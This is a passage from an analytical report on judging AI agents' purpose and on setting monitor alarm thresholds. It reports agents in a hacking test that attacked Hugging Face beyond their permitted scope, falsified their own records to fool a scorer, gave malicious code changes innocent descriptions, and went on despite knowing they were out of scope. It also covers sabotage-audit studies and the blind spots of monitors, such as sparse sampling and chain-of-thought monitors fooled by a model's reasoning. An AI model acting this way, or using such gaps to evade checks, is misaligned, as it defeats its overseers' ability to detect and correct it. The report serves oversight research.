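| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, but nearly as many mentioned solutions or records, so these labels do little to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers therefore had the model pick each agent's main reason. It picked the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

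The lead is clear but not very secure. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and 15 mistakes in the same direction would have made the two groups equal. The category of solutions and records is also ambiguous, since an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think many agents in this group had similar reasons, which would make the 60 per cent figure too low.

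Agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from the agents that led it. One agent that became an important coordinator wrote that it might find logs of earlier attempts at its exact task, and that even failed attempts could contain something new. This sounds more like a search for a solution. But the agent also wrote that it had plenty of budget left and could help the other agents.

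The agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. A monitor that had to assign each agent one definite goal would have made their purposes look more precise than they were.

### Requests, assignments and sacrifices

The messages on the board are a useful check on the reasoning because other agents acted on them. An agent that misdescribed what it needed would have received the wrong help.

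By 10 July, most of the messages were about ways to make a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. When one agent announced that it had falsified part of its own record, another immediately asked whether this could help to fake the capture of a flag. Falsifying a record could serve many purposes, but the question shows that the second agent was thinking about using it to fake a capture.

To collect information about the scorer, some agents also gave up their own chances of passing. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their runs, often knowing they would not be around to use the results. One agent pressed a reluctant volunteer to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already seen its flag and so had nothing to lose, while the information could save hundreds of others. An agent that wanted only the answer to its own task would have had no reason to volunteer.

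These experiments are direct evidence about the larger project to fool the scorer, but only indirect evidence about the attack that grew out of it. One incident during the attack connects the two more closely. An agent that had coordinated much of the research on the scorer asked others to look inside Hugging Face's network for a link to the programs in the test. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if it cared about the test and not about Hugging Face's data. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

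The same coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that received them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Such an agent might write only that it was joining a team, and a monitor would have to read another agent's trace to learn what the work was for. If the billing company used several agents, it would have to read their messages to each other as well as their traces.

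OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, still gives the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. The METR and Redwood researchers had not seen that report before publication. The researchers' explanation seems better supported, because it accounts for agents that kept going after they had their flags. OpenAI itself reports that the models tried to hide from the evaluator how they had obtained their flags. Still, two groups with access to raw reasoning from the same incident described the agents' motive differently, even though many of the agents had written down their reasons.

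### Whether the agents knew they were out of scope

An agent in a hacking test might think that any computer it can reach is part of the test. If the agents had made this mistake, the attack would have been a misunderstanding rather than deliberate misconduct.

Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised it was not. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

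Some agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. When another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, the third agent dropped the plan, although both were working from a computer that agents had hacked.

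Objections like these rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried.

The written statements rule out an honest misunderstanding by the agents that made them, which would have been hard to do from their actions alone. They are not evidence that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, since an agent can knowingly break a rule to cheat without having any interest in the victim. Under the definition that Ward and colleagues use, the damage was probably a side effect, because agents that could have learnt about the scorer elsewhere would have had little reason to attack the company.

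The agents wanted to conceal from the scorer how they had obtained their flags, so Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) is partly right to describe the attack as an effort to cover up the cheating. But that description could suggest that the agents were hiding from people, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about doing so. In the clearest cases, agents attached innocent descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little evidence that its agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

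### What the inquiry cost, and what it could miss

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the messages from the board. They used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript to investigate a known incident.

Even so, the investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

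GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, a weakness that directly affects judgements of purpose. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked for a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no specific sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

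The choice of transcripts could also have misled the investigators. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Such a sample is poor evidence of motive because it favours agents that were deeply involved in the attack and can leave out the work that led up to it.

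For the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the board. To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified the likely author of each of six more.

The investigators discovered only on this visit that agents had tampered with their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained results that an agent had falsified. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors rely on a different record.

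The agents falsified the record of their actions but do not seem to have falsified their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would read everything except their reasoning. In this case, the reasoning may therefore have been the more reliable part of the trace.

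The researchers also could not test their conclusion by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Otherwise they could have told new agents exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether they still attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. If an agent's purpose is a pattern across many situations, answering those questions is part of establishing that purpose.

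People outside the inquiry can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish no more than 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. Some quotations in their report are therefore paraphrases. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

### What would carry over to the billing job

The agents' openness helped the investigators. OpenAI describes the agents as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluator. The billing company could not count on the same openness from an agent that expected somebody to read its reasoning, or from a model like GPT-6 Astra, which tends to write fewer incriminating statements.

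The investigators also had many agents to compare, so the overall pattern could be right even if the model mislabelled some of the 100 reasons for joining. The company has only one delivered suite and one trace to explain, so a single misreading could reverse its conclusion.

The attack was also easy to recognise as misconduct without knowing its motive. The agents had permission to attack one program but attacked another company instead, so a monitor with a list of permitted targets could have identified the attack without reading any of their reasoning. A search for vulnerabilities would not have been suspicious in itself, because hacking was the assigned skill and honest agents spent their time searching for them too. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that a system it already offers for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

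If the agent in the billing job has permission to edit the whole program, it could commit sabotage without exceeding its permissions, because Fault 6 would go into a file it is allowed to change. The company would need to judge the purpose of the edit to know whether any misconduct had occurred, whereas the Hugging Face investigators already knew about the misconduct and wanted to explain it. The company can make misconduct easier to identify by narrowing the agent's permissions. If an agent shortening the test run may not edit the live billing code, any edit there is out of scope, whatever reason the agent gives.

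The argument about the flags could also work on a single trace. It requires finding a point at which the agent already had what it supposedly wanted, and checking what it did next. If the billing agent has a short list that catches everything the full suite catches, and then spends another hour probing the currency code, it probably wants something more than a short list. The company would still have to find out what the agent expected, because an honest agent might continue if it wrongly believed that the company would require further tests before accepting its list, just as the agents in ExploitGym kept working to satisfy a check that did not exist.

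## Setting an alarm threshold when honest work looks the same

The Hugging Face investigators knew which agents had misbehaved before they asked why, but a company that monitors ordinary work first has to decide which traces to investigate. Its monitor typically gives each trace a suspicion score, and the company chooses the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more sabotage but interrupts more honest work.

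At a given threshold, a monitor's detection rate, *D*, is the share of sabotage traces that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of honest traces that do.

### The best that any monitor can do

If honest agents and saboteurs produce exactly the same traces in the same proportions, the monitor, which sees only the trace, will flag both at the same rate, however capable it is. If it flags 30 per cent of the saboteurs, it will also flag 30 per cent of the honest agents. This would happen in the billing job if the trace ended after the six steps that the two plans share.

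Usually the traces will differ a little. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that an honest agent produces trace *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a saboteur does. If the monitor flags a set of traces *A*, then

*D* − *F* = sum over the traces *x* in *A* of (*S*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)).

This sum is largest when *A* contains every trace that saboteurs produce more often than honest agents do, and no others. Its value is then the total variation distance between the two distributions:

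TV = ½ × sum over all traces *x* of |*S*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|.

The sum is halved because it counts the difference twice, once over traces more common among saboteurs and once over traces more common among honest agents. The distance is the share of honest agents' traces that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no trace comes from both kinds of agent. For every monitor, *D* − *F* ≤ TV.

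Suppose the billing company looks at two things when the agent hands over its suite, and the saboteur is careful enough to behave much like an honest agent. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Trace | Honest agents | Saboteurs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every uncaught fault, picks a balanced list | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Reports every uncaught fault, picks a list with few currency tests | 20% | 24% | +4 |
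| Leaves out a fault, picks a balanced list | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Leaves out a fault, picks a list with few currency tests | 2% | 10% | +8 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, so the total variation distance is half that, 20 points or 0.20. A monitor that flags the last three rows reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. If it flags only the last row, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent. If it flags everything, both rates are 100 per cent and the gap is zero.

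A more capable monitor cannot exceed the limit using the same evidence. The company can raise the limit by collecting evidence that differs more between the two kinds of agent, or by changing the job so that they have to behave differently. Giving the monitor a summary instead of the full trace cannot raise the limit and may lower it, because different traces may have the same summary.

### Auditors who could not tell sabotage from mistakes

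In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can make this distinction when they have plenty of evidence. One researcher ran ten new AI safety studies honestly, then repeated most of them, aiming for a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 honest traces and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, each of a single trace. They had the final report, the code, a log of commands and file changes, and two audits written by an AI model. They could use other AI models and rerun any experiment, and they had 90 minutes of working time.

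The auditors knew that each trace had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged. With an alarm threshold at 50 per cent confidence, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged cases they examined (55 per cent) and 17 of the 49 honest ones (35 per cent). Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent raised the detection rate to 82 per cent, but also the false-alarm rate to 73 per cent.

Given a random pair of cases, one sabotaged and one honest, the human auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, which is within the margin of uncertainty. The best AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 74 and 73 per cent even though they could not run experiments, but their lead over the human auditors is also uncertain.

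The auditors' main difficulty was that honest research also contains errors, dead ends and questionable choices. One study tested whether an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. In a sabotaged version, the researcher avoided the method that had worked in the honest version and concluded that the attack failed. One of the three auditors noticed the omission but still thought sabotage was less likely than not. That was reasonable, since an honest researcher might have overlooked the method.

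These results may be too pessimistic for monitors that can read a chain of thought. The logs did not include the researcher's private thinking, so they resemble the trace of an agent that acts without writing down its reasons. One skilled person, who already knew the honest results, also carried out all the sabotage. But the auditors had more time for each trace than a company could give to routine work, and sabotage was far more common than it is likely to be in practice.

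### Ten sabotaged jobs in a million

The base rate is the share of all traces in which the behaviour is present. If it is low, even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a developer's agents do a million jobs like the billing job, ten of which are sabotage, and the monitor has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the ten cases of sabotage. It will also flag about 10,000 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be true.

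With a base rate of *b*, the general formula is

share of alarms that are true = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The next table keeps the detection rate at 95 per cent and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.00095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |

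For half the alarms to be true, the monitor can flag only about one in 105,000 honest jobs. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect monitor would find only 0.5 more saboteurs on average. The table's figures are also optimistic, since a stricter threshold would normally lower the detection rate.

It would be hard to show that a monitor was this accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.00095 per cent, the developer would have to run the monitor on about 315,000 jobs known to be honest and get no alarms. A test on a few hundred traces can't distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from one a hundred times lower.

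Common ways of scoring monitors don't reveal the problem. The combined score that Guan and colleagues use rewards correct clearances, yet it would still give 0.94 out of 1 to a monitor with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms. The gap between *D* and *F* can also mislead. It is 20 points both for a monitor that catches half of saboteurs and flags 30 per cent of honest agents, and for one that catches 20 per cent of saboteurs and flags no honest agents. In a million jobs with ten saboteurs, the first would find five saboteurs and raise roughly 300,000 false alarms, while the second would find two and raise none. When sabotage is rare, even a small amount of evidence that honest agents almost never produce is therefore more useful than plentiful evidence that they often produce.

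Shenoy and colleagues make a similar calculation for their auditors. If 1 per cent of traces were sabotaged and the auditors performed as they did in the study, only 1.6 per cent of their alarms would be true. If ten traces in a million were sabotaged, about one alarm in 64,000 would be true. Auditors who knew that sabotage was so rare would presumably be slower to suspect it, so these figures are only illustrative.

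Nobody knows the base rate of sabotage, but published rates of other misbehaviour suggest that ten in a million is not absurdly low. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of the model's completions (two in a million) and attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent (a hundred in a million). The rates per job could be higher because a job can involve many completions, and the published rates leave out whatever the monitoring missed.

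### How Anthropic narrows down its alarms

Developers can reduce the number of alarms people must review by adding a second automatic check. If a second monitor had the same accuracy as the one in the example and made independent mistakes, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep 9 of the 9.5 true ones. In practice, the two monitors may share blind spots, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

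After four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic looked for similar cases in two stages. It first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9 per cent). Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe.

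The 1.9 per cent is not a false-alarm rate for sabotage, because an agent can have good reasons to write a web address. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and did not conclude that they were sabotage. The figures do show that a broad first search can leave more for the next stage than people could read. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it did not cover the relevant transcripts.

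Anthropic sends far fewer cases to people in its routine monitoring of its own staff's use of AI. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that a second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. At that pace, reviewing the 10,000 alarms in the example would take almost four years. The 50 cases are those left after filtering, so they don't show how often the first stage is wrong.

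The volume is also low because Anthropic's monitors don't read everything. The same commentary describes one monitor that reads both what a model is asked and what it writes. It samples 25 per cent of the consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02 per cent of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

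Even a perfect monitor will miss a given saboteur 499 times out of 500 if it reads only one trace in 500, chosen at random. Random sampling reduces true and false alarms in the same proportion, so reviewers have less to read, but the share of alarms that are true stays the same. Sampling is better for estimating how common a behaviour is than for stopping a particular agent.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

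A developer does not need half its alarms to be true. If a missed saboteur could do enormous damage, it may be worth checking thousands of honest jobs to find one. Let *p* be the probability that a trace is sabotage, given everything the monitor has seen. Let *c* be the cost of acting on an honest trace, and *m* the extra harm from failing to act on a sabotaged one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

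*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / *m*.

The company should review a trace when the odds of sabotage exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If reviewing an honest trace costs $200 and missing a saboteur costs $2 million, the company should review any trace with odds above 1 to 10,000, even though almost every such trace will be honest. If ten jobs in a million are sabotage, the odds before anyone reads a trace are about 1 to 100,000. To justify a review, a saboteur would have to be at least ten times as likely as an honest agent to produce the trace.

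None of the traces in the four-row example meets this standard, since a saboteur is only five times as likely as an honest agent to produce the most suspicious one. On that evidence alone, the company should review none of them. If missing a saboteur costs $20 million, the required ratio falls to 1, and the company should review the traces in the last three rows. It would spend $60 million on about 300,000 reviews and catch five saboteurs who would have done $100 million of damage.

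The calculation supports reading 300,000 traces, but hardly any company could find enough people to do it. The rule gives every false alarm the same weight, but false alarms do much more harm once reviewers are fully occupied. A company that can review only 20,000 traces should start with the most suspicious. In the example, it would read the traces in the last row and find, on average, one saboteur among about 20,000 honest agents.

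The rule also assumes that a review always determines whether sabotage occurred. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors fully identified the planted flaws only 17 per cent of the time. If reviewers recognise sabotage in one case in five, a review prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. In the $2 million example, the trace would then have to be 50 times as likely to come from a saboteur, rather than 10 times. Paying for better reviews can therefore make it worthwhile to review more traces.

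Most of the inputs are guesses. If the base rate were 100 in a million instead of 10, the required ratio would fall from 10 to 1, and a threshold set for the lower rate would be far too strict. The company should calculate the threshold for several plausible base rates and see whether its decision changes. It should also use a separate *c* and *m* for each possible response, because blocking a job costs more than rerunning a few tests and so requires stronger evidence.

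### Costs that are easy to leave out

Reviewers' time is the easiest burden to estimate. If each of the 10,000 false alarms took 90 minutes to review, all of them would take 15,000 hours, or seven to eight years of full-time work for one person. The audits in the sabotage study suggest that 90 minutes is often too short.

Delays can cost more than reviews when a monitor is able to stop an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for its test environments that watches for attempts to escape or to reach the internet. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes sense for dangerous tests, but a long job gives such a system many chances to be wrong. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* actions is

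1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

provided the errors are independent. With *f* at 0.1 per cent and 1,000 actions, the monitor would stop 63 per cent of honest jobs. Errors probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the figure lower, but a developer should still measure false alarms per job as well as per action.

Reviewers who see many false alarms can also learn to ignore true ones. In the million-job example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of real cases and tired reviewers dismiss half of those, the system as a whole catches only 47.5 per cent.

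Anthropic has had a similar problem with alarms about training environments rather than agents. Its automatic monitors flagged environments that a model could cheat in, and a person had to judge each one. By spring 2026, new problems were appearing faster than staff could fix or filter them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them in that time. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make its monitors more precise. It does not attribute the dismissals to fatigue, so reviewers may have had other reasons.

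False alarms can discourage candid reasoning, which is the harm companies are most likely to overlook. An honest billing agent might write that fault 6 would get past every test and that somebody could exploit it, then recommend a new test. An oversensitive monitor would flag this reasoning, even though the company wants the agent to think about exactly this kind of problem.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, found that monitors often react to this kind of openness. They gave six fairly small open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked the responses for misbehaviour. The researchers multiplied the share of responses it flagged by the share in which the tested model kept its original answer despite the hint. This measure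 of oversensitivity averaged 31 to 59 per cent, depending on the model, while the corresponding measure of missed misbehaviour averaged 1 to 4 per cent.

The oversensitivity figure is not an ordinary false-alarm rate. Multiplying the two shares gives the true overlap only if the monitor is equally likely to flag responses that follow the hint and responses that don't. Even so, for several of the models the monitor must have flagged about half the responses or more, while the models switched to the hinted answer in only about 20 to 27 per cent of cases. The researchers think the monitor gave too much weight to details such as whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and too little to whether the model had resisted it.

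As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had monitors name the type of misbehaviour, quote evidence for it and state their confidence. They also trained a small monitor on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored highest for six of the eight kinds of hint, but its training data came from the same questions and kinds of hint as the test. On hints that offered unauthorised information, which are the closest to real misconduct, it scored 53 to 79 out of 100, compared with 81 to 84 for the untrained version.

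If a developer penalizes a model when alarms like these fire, the model can learn to hide misconduct, as Baker and colleagues found. The penalty can also discourage a model from mentioning a hint that it never followed. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but found that some of its training runs had done so by accident. When it added a new classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

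The pressure can also come from outside training. To reduce false alarms, a company might tell its agent to stop speculating about how faults could be exploited, or choose the model that sets off the fewest alarms. Either decision would make future sabotage harder to detect. In the cost rule, this harm belongs in *c*, but it is hard to estimate because it appears only in later jobs.

### Reporting the difficult cases separately

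A monitor's average accuracy depends on how many of its test cases are easy. Some sabotage is obvious from the actions alone, such as when an agent puts an uncaught fault into live billing code it has no permission to edit. In other cases, only the reasoning could reveal the purpose. Shiromani and Richter found that actions alone revealed about 77 per cent of the cheating in their test set. A company that wants to know what it gains from reading the chain of thought needs the monitor's results on the remaining cases.

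Suppose that two monitors read the same 1,000 sabotage traces and have the same false-alarm rate.

| Sabotage traces | Number | Monitor A catches | Monitor B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions give it away | 800 | 792 (99%) | 640 (80%) |
| Only the reasoning could help | 200 | 40 (20%) | 192 (96%) |
| All | 1,000 | 832 (83.2%) | 832 (83.2%) |

The averages are identical, but the monitors are good at different things. If the company already has a reliable monitor for actions, monitor A will catch at most 40 more cases and monitor B up to 192. If saboteurs learnt to avoid obvious actions, so that 900 of the 1,000 cases depended on the reasoning, monitor A would catch 279 and monitor B would catch 944.

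A saboteur has good reason to make that change. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the researcher rated how easy each attack would be to catch, and no auditor, human or AI, identified any of the flaws in the two attacks rated hardest. The auditors were no less suspicious of those traces overall than of the others, though two attacks are too few to establish much. A test that includes whatever sabotage the testers happened to think of may therefore contain more easy cases than a real saboteur would produce.

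To separate the groups, the developer can run a monitor that sees only actions and results, at the intended false-alarm rate. The sabotage that this monitor misses forms the difficult group. A stronger action monitor will leave a smaller group, so the developer should report which monitor it used. Some cases in the group may be impossible for any monitor to catch, because the reasoning doesn't reveal the purpose either. The limit on *D* − *F* applies to each group separately, and for these cases it could be close to zero.

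The developer should also report separately how often reading the chain of thought causes a monitor to miss something that the actions would have revealed, because a single average could hide these misses behind successes elsewhere. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought on these incidents, and they missed this one because they concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

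False alarms need the same treatment. Suppose a monitor checks a million honest jobs. Of these, 990,000 are routine, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. The other 10,000 require an agent to study faults that no test catches, and the monitor wrongly flags 40 per cent of those. It raises 990 false alarms in the first group and 4,000 in the second, so its overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5 per cent. The billing job belongs to the second group, so the company should expect the monitor to flag 40 per cent of the honest agents that work on it.

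## Deciding what to do when the purpose stays unclear

Suppose the monitor flags the billing agent and the company runs every check it can. The agent's short suite catches every seeded fault that the full suite does. The agent picked the list with fewer currency tests, which was indeed faster, and left fault 6 out of its report. It looked up no reviewers and has not touched the live code. When the company gives it other long lists to copy, it drops a row from about one list in five. Either a careless but honest agent or a patient saboteur could have produced this trace.

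The company still has to decide whether to accept the suite and whether to give the same model more work. The agent's purpose matters much more to the second decision.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | What it can reveal | What it costs honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Let the suite stand | Whether fault 6 later turns up in the billing code | Nothing |
| Ask the agent to justify a step | Claims that the company can check | A short interruption |
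| Have a person review the suite | Weak protection, whatever caused it | Reviewers' time and a delay |
| Repeat the job with another agent | Whether the task leads other agents to the same choice | Up to the price of a second job |
| Forbid the step from now on | Later violations, with no need to judge purpose | Every honest use of the step |

The company can keep the suite and still add a test for fault 6, since the matrix shows that no existing test catches it. This is worth doing at almost any probability of sabotage, because adding a test takes little effort and so needs little evidence to justify it. But once the test exists, nobody will find out whether the agent would have used the gap. A saboteur could also look for faults that nobody seeded, which the matrix doesn't include.

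Asking the agent why it left out fault 6 probably won't reveal much, because a careless agent and a saboteur can both say they missed the row. The answer is more useful if it includes something the company can check, such as a claim that customers can no longer reach that part of the program. The company should also ask about several unremarkable choices at the same time, so the question doesn't reveal which one looked suspicious.

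Even a brief question is a burden if a monitor asks it constantly. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built this cost into the training of a monitor for conversations between users and a chatbot. The monitor can do nothing, have the chatbot ask what the user wants, steer its answer or tell it to refuse. Half of the monitor's reward depends on how harmless the conversation turns out to be, and half on how sparingly it intervenes. When the user's goal is benign, the half for restraint is 1 if the monitor stays silent and otherwise

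0.3 × (*T* − *n*) / *T*,

where *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number in which it intervened. One needless question in a harmless five-turn conversation therefore cuts the total reward from 1 to 0.62. When the goal is malicious, the monitor gets full marks for restraint if it intervenes once or twice, and none if it never does.

The trained monitor reduced harm considerably and caused few needless refusals. But the researchers could calculate the reward only because they had already labelled each goal as benign or malicious, and the billing company has no such label for its agent.

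Human review is slow, and Schulz suggests having people monitor rare cases and trusted AI systems monitor common ones. The company should ask its reviewer about the suite rather than the agent's motive. To judge the motive, the reviewer would have to explain a choice that might not be a flaw, and the auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues seldom fully identified even flaws that had been planted. The reviewer can try the suite on newly planted faults without any theory about the agent.

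Repeating the job takes less work than it seems, because other agents can reuse the matrix and only have to choose a list. Suppose the company gives the matrix to 20 agents from a different model family. If nine of them pick the list with few currency tests, that choice is little evidence against the original agent. Even if none of them picks it, 20 runs are too few to rule out that as many as 14 per cent of honest agents would.

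The company can also keep every test that appears on either of two agents' lists. Neither agent can then remove a test on its own, although the suite will be longer than necessary. This protects the company less if both agents run on the same model, since they might make the same choice for the same bad reason.

Forbidding a step works best when honest agents rarely need it. An agent shortening a test run has hardly any reason to edit live billing code, so a ban on such edits would rarely interfere with its work. A ban on listing uncaught faults would be a mistake, because it would stop conscientious agents from reporting them. A ban can help with future jobs, as can redesigning the task so that agents with different purposes act differently earlier, but neither reveals the agent's purpose in the finished job.

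### Judging the work by its effects

Some of these responses can be used without judging the agent's purpose, and there is a case for treating every agent this way. The company could require a shortened suite to catch, in every module, at least 98 per cent as many newly planted faults as the suite it replaces. It would reject any suite that failed, whether the agent was malicious or careless and regardless of any explanation in the trace.

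Schulz makes a related distinction between two kinds of safety case, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A control safety case argues that something would prevent the system from causing one, while a trustworthiness safety case argues that the system could cause one but will reliably choose not to. Schulz considers trustworthiness harder to establish, so a company that can rely on control has good reason to.

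A rule about effects covers only the harm that somebody measures, at the time they measure it. When the billing agent delivers its test suite, fault 6 has done no damage. If the agent puts the fault into the currency code a month later, the rule for test suites will not apply to that job.

Harm can also be split across so many jobs that no single job breaks the rule. If the company shortens its test suite every month and each version catches 98 per cent of what the previous one caught, after a year the suite will catch 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent, of what the original caught. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with the original. It would be harder to write a rule to catch an agent that loosened a test in one job, removed a log in another and changed the rounding in a third.

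Guo and colleagues found that chatbots are bad at recognising harmful goals spread over several messages. They gave three models harmful goals, either in a single request or through a conversation in which a simulated user worked towards the goal step by step. From single requests to conversations, the harm score rose from 0 to 14 per cent for GPT-5-mini, from 1 to 42 for Qwen3-4B and from 10 to 86 for Llama-3.1-8B. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce something harmful, and in this study the users had the harmful purpose, rather than the models. Still, the results suggest that a monitor should look at an agent's jobs together. To connect a loosened test with a missing log, for example, it would have to work out what purpose both could serve.

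### What a finding of purpose would change

Rules about effects treat error and sabotage alike. This makes sense when the company is deciding whether to install the suite, because customers will get the same wrong invoices either way, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do with the model.

If the model is careless, the company can keep using it and add a script that compares each report with the matrix. If the model is a saboteur, the company has to recheck its earlier work, including jobs where nobody noticed a problem. It also has to worry about every other copy of the model, since all copies share the same learned parameters and could behave the same way.

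The right retraining also depends on whether the model was careless or sabotaging the work. A penalty for incomplete lists might teach a careless model to count its rows, but a saboteur might learn only that the company checks lists, and look for a gap that no list would show. Conversely, a developer who mistook carelessness for sabotage might penalise the model for examining uncaught faults, which an honest agent should do.

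The best argument against acting on an agent's inferred purpose is that the company will often be wrong about it. In the earlier example with careless agents, the odds of sabotage were only about 7 to 10,000 after two suspicious steps. A company that stopped using agents on that evidence would reject about 1,400 honest agents for every saboteur.

This is a good reason to decide on the suite without waiting to establish the model's purpose. It is a weaker reason to stop investigating, because the company can accept or reject the suite today based on its effects and take more time to study the model. Meanwhile, it can restrict what the model may edit, which does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be false.

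### When an act counts as a criminal attempt

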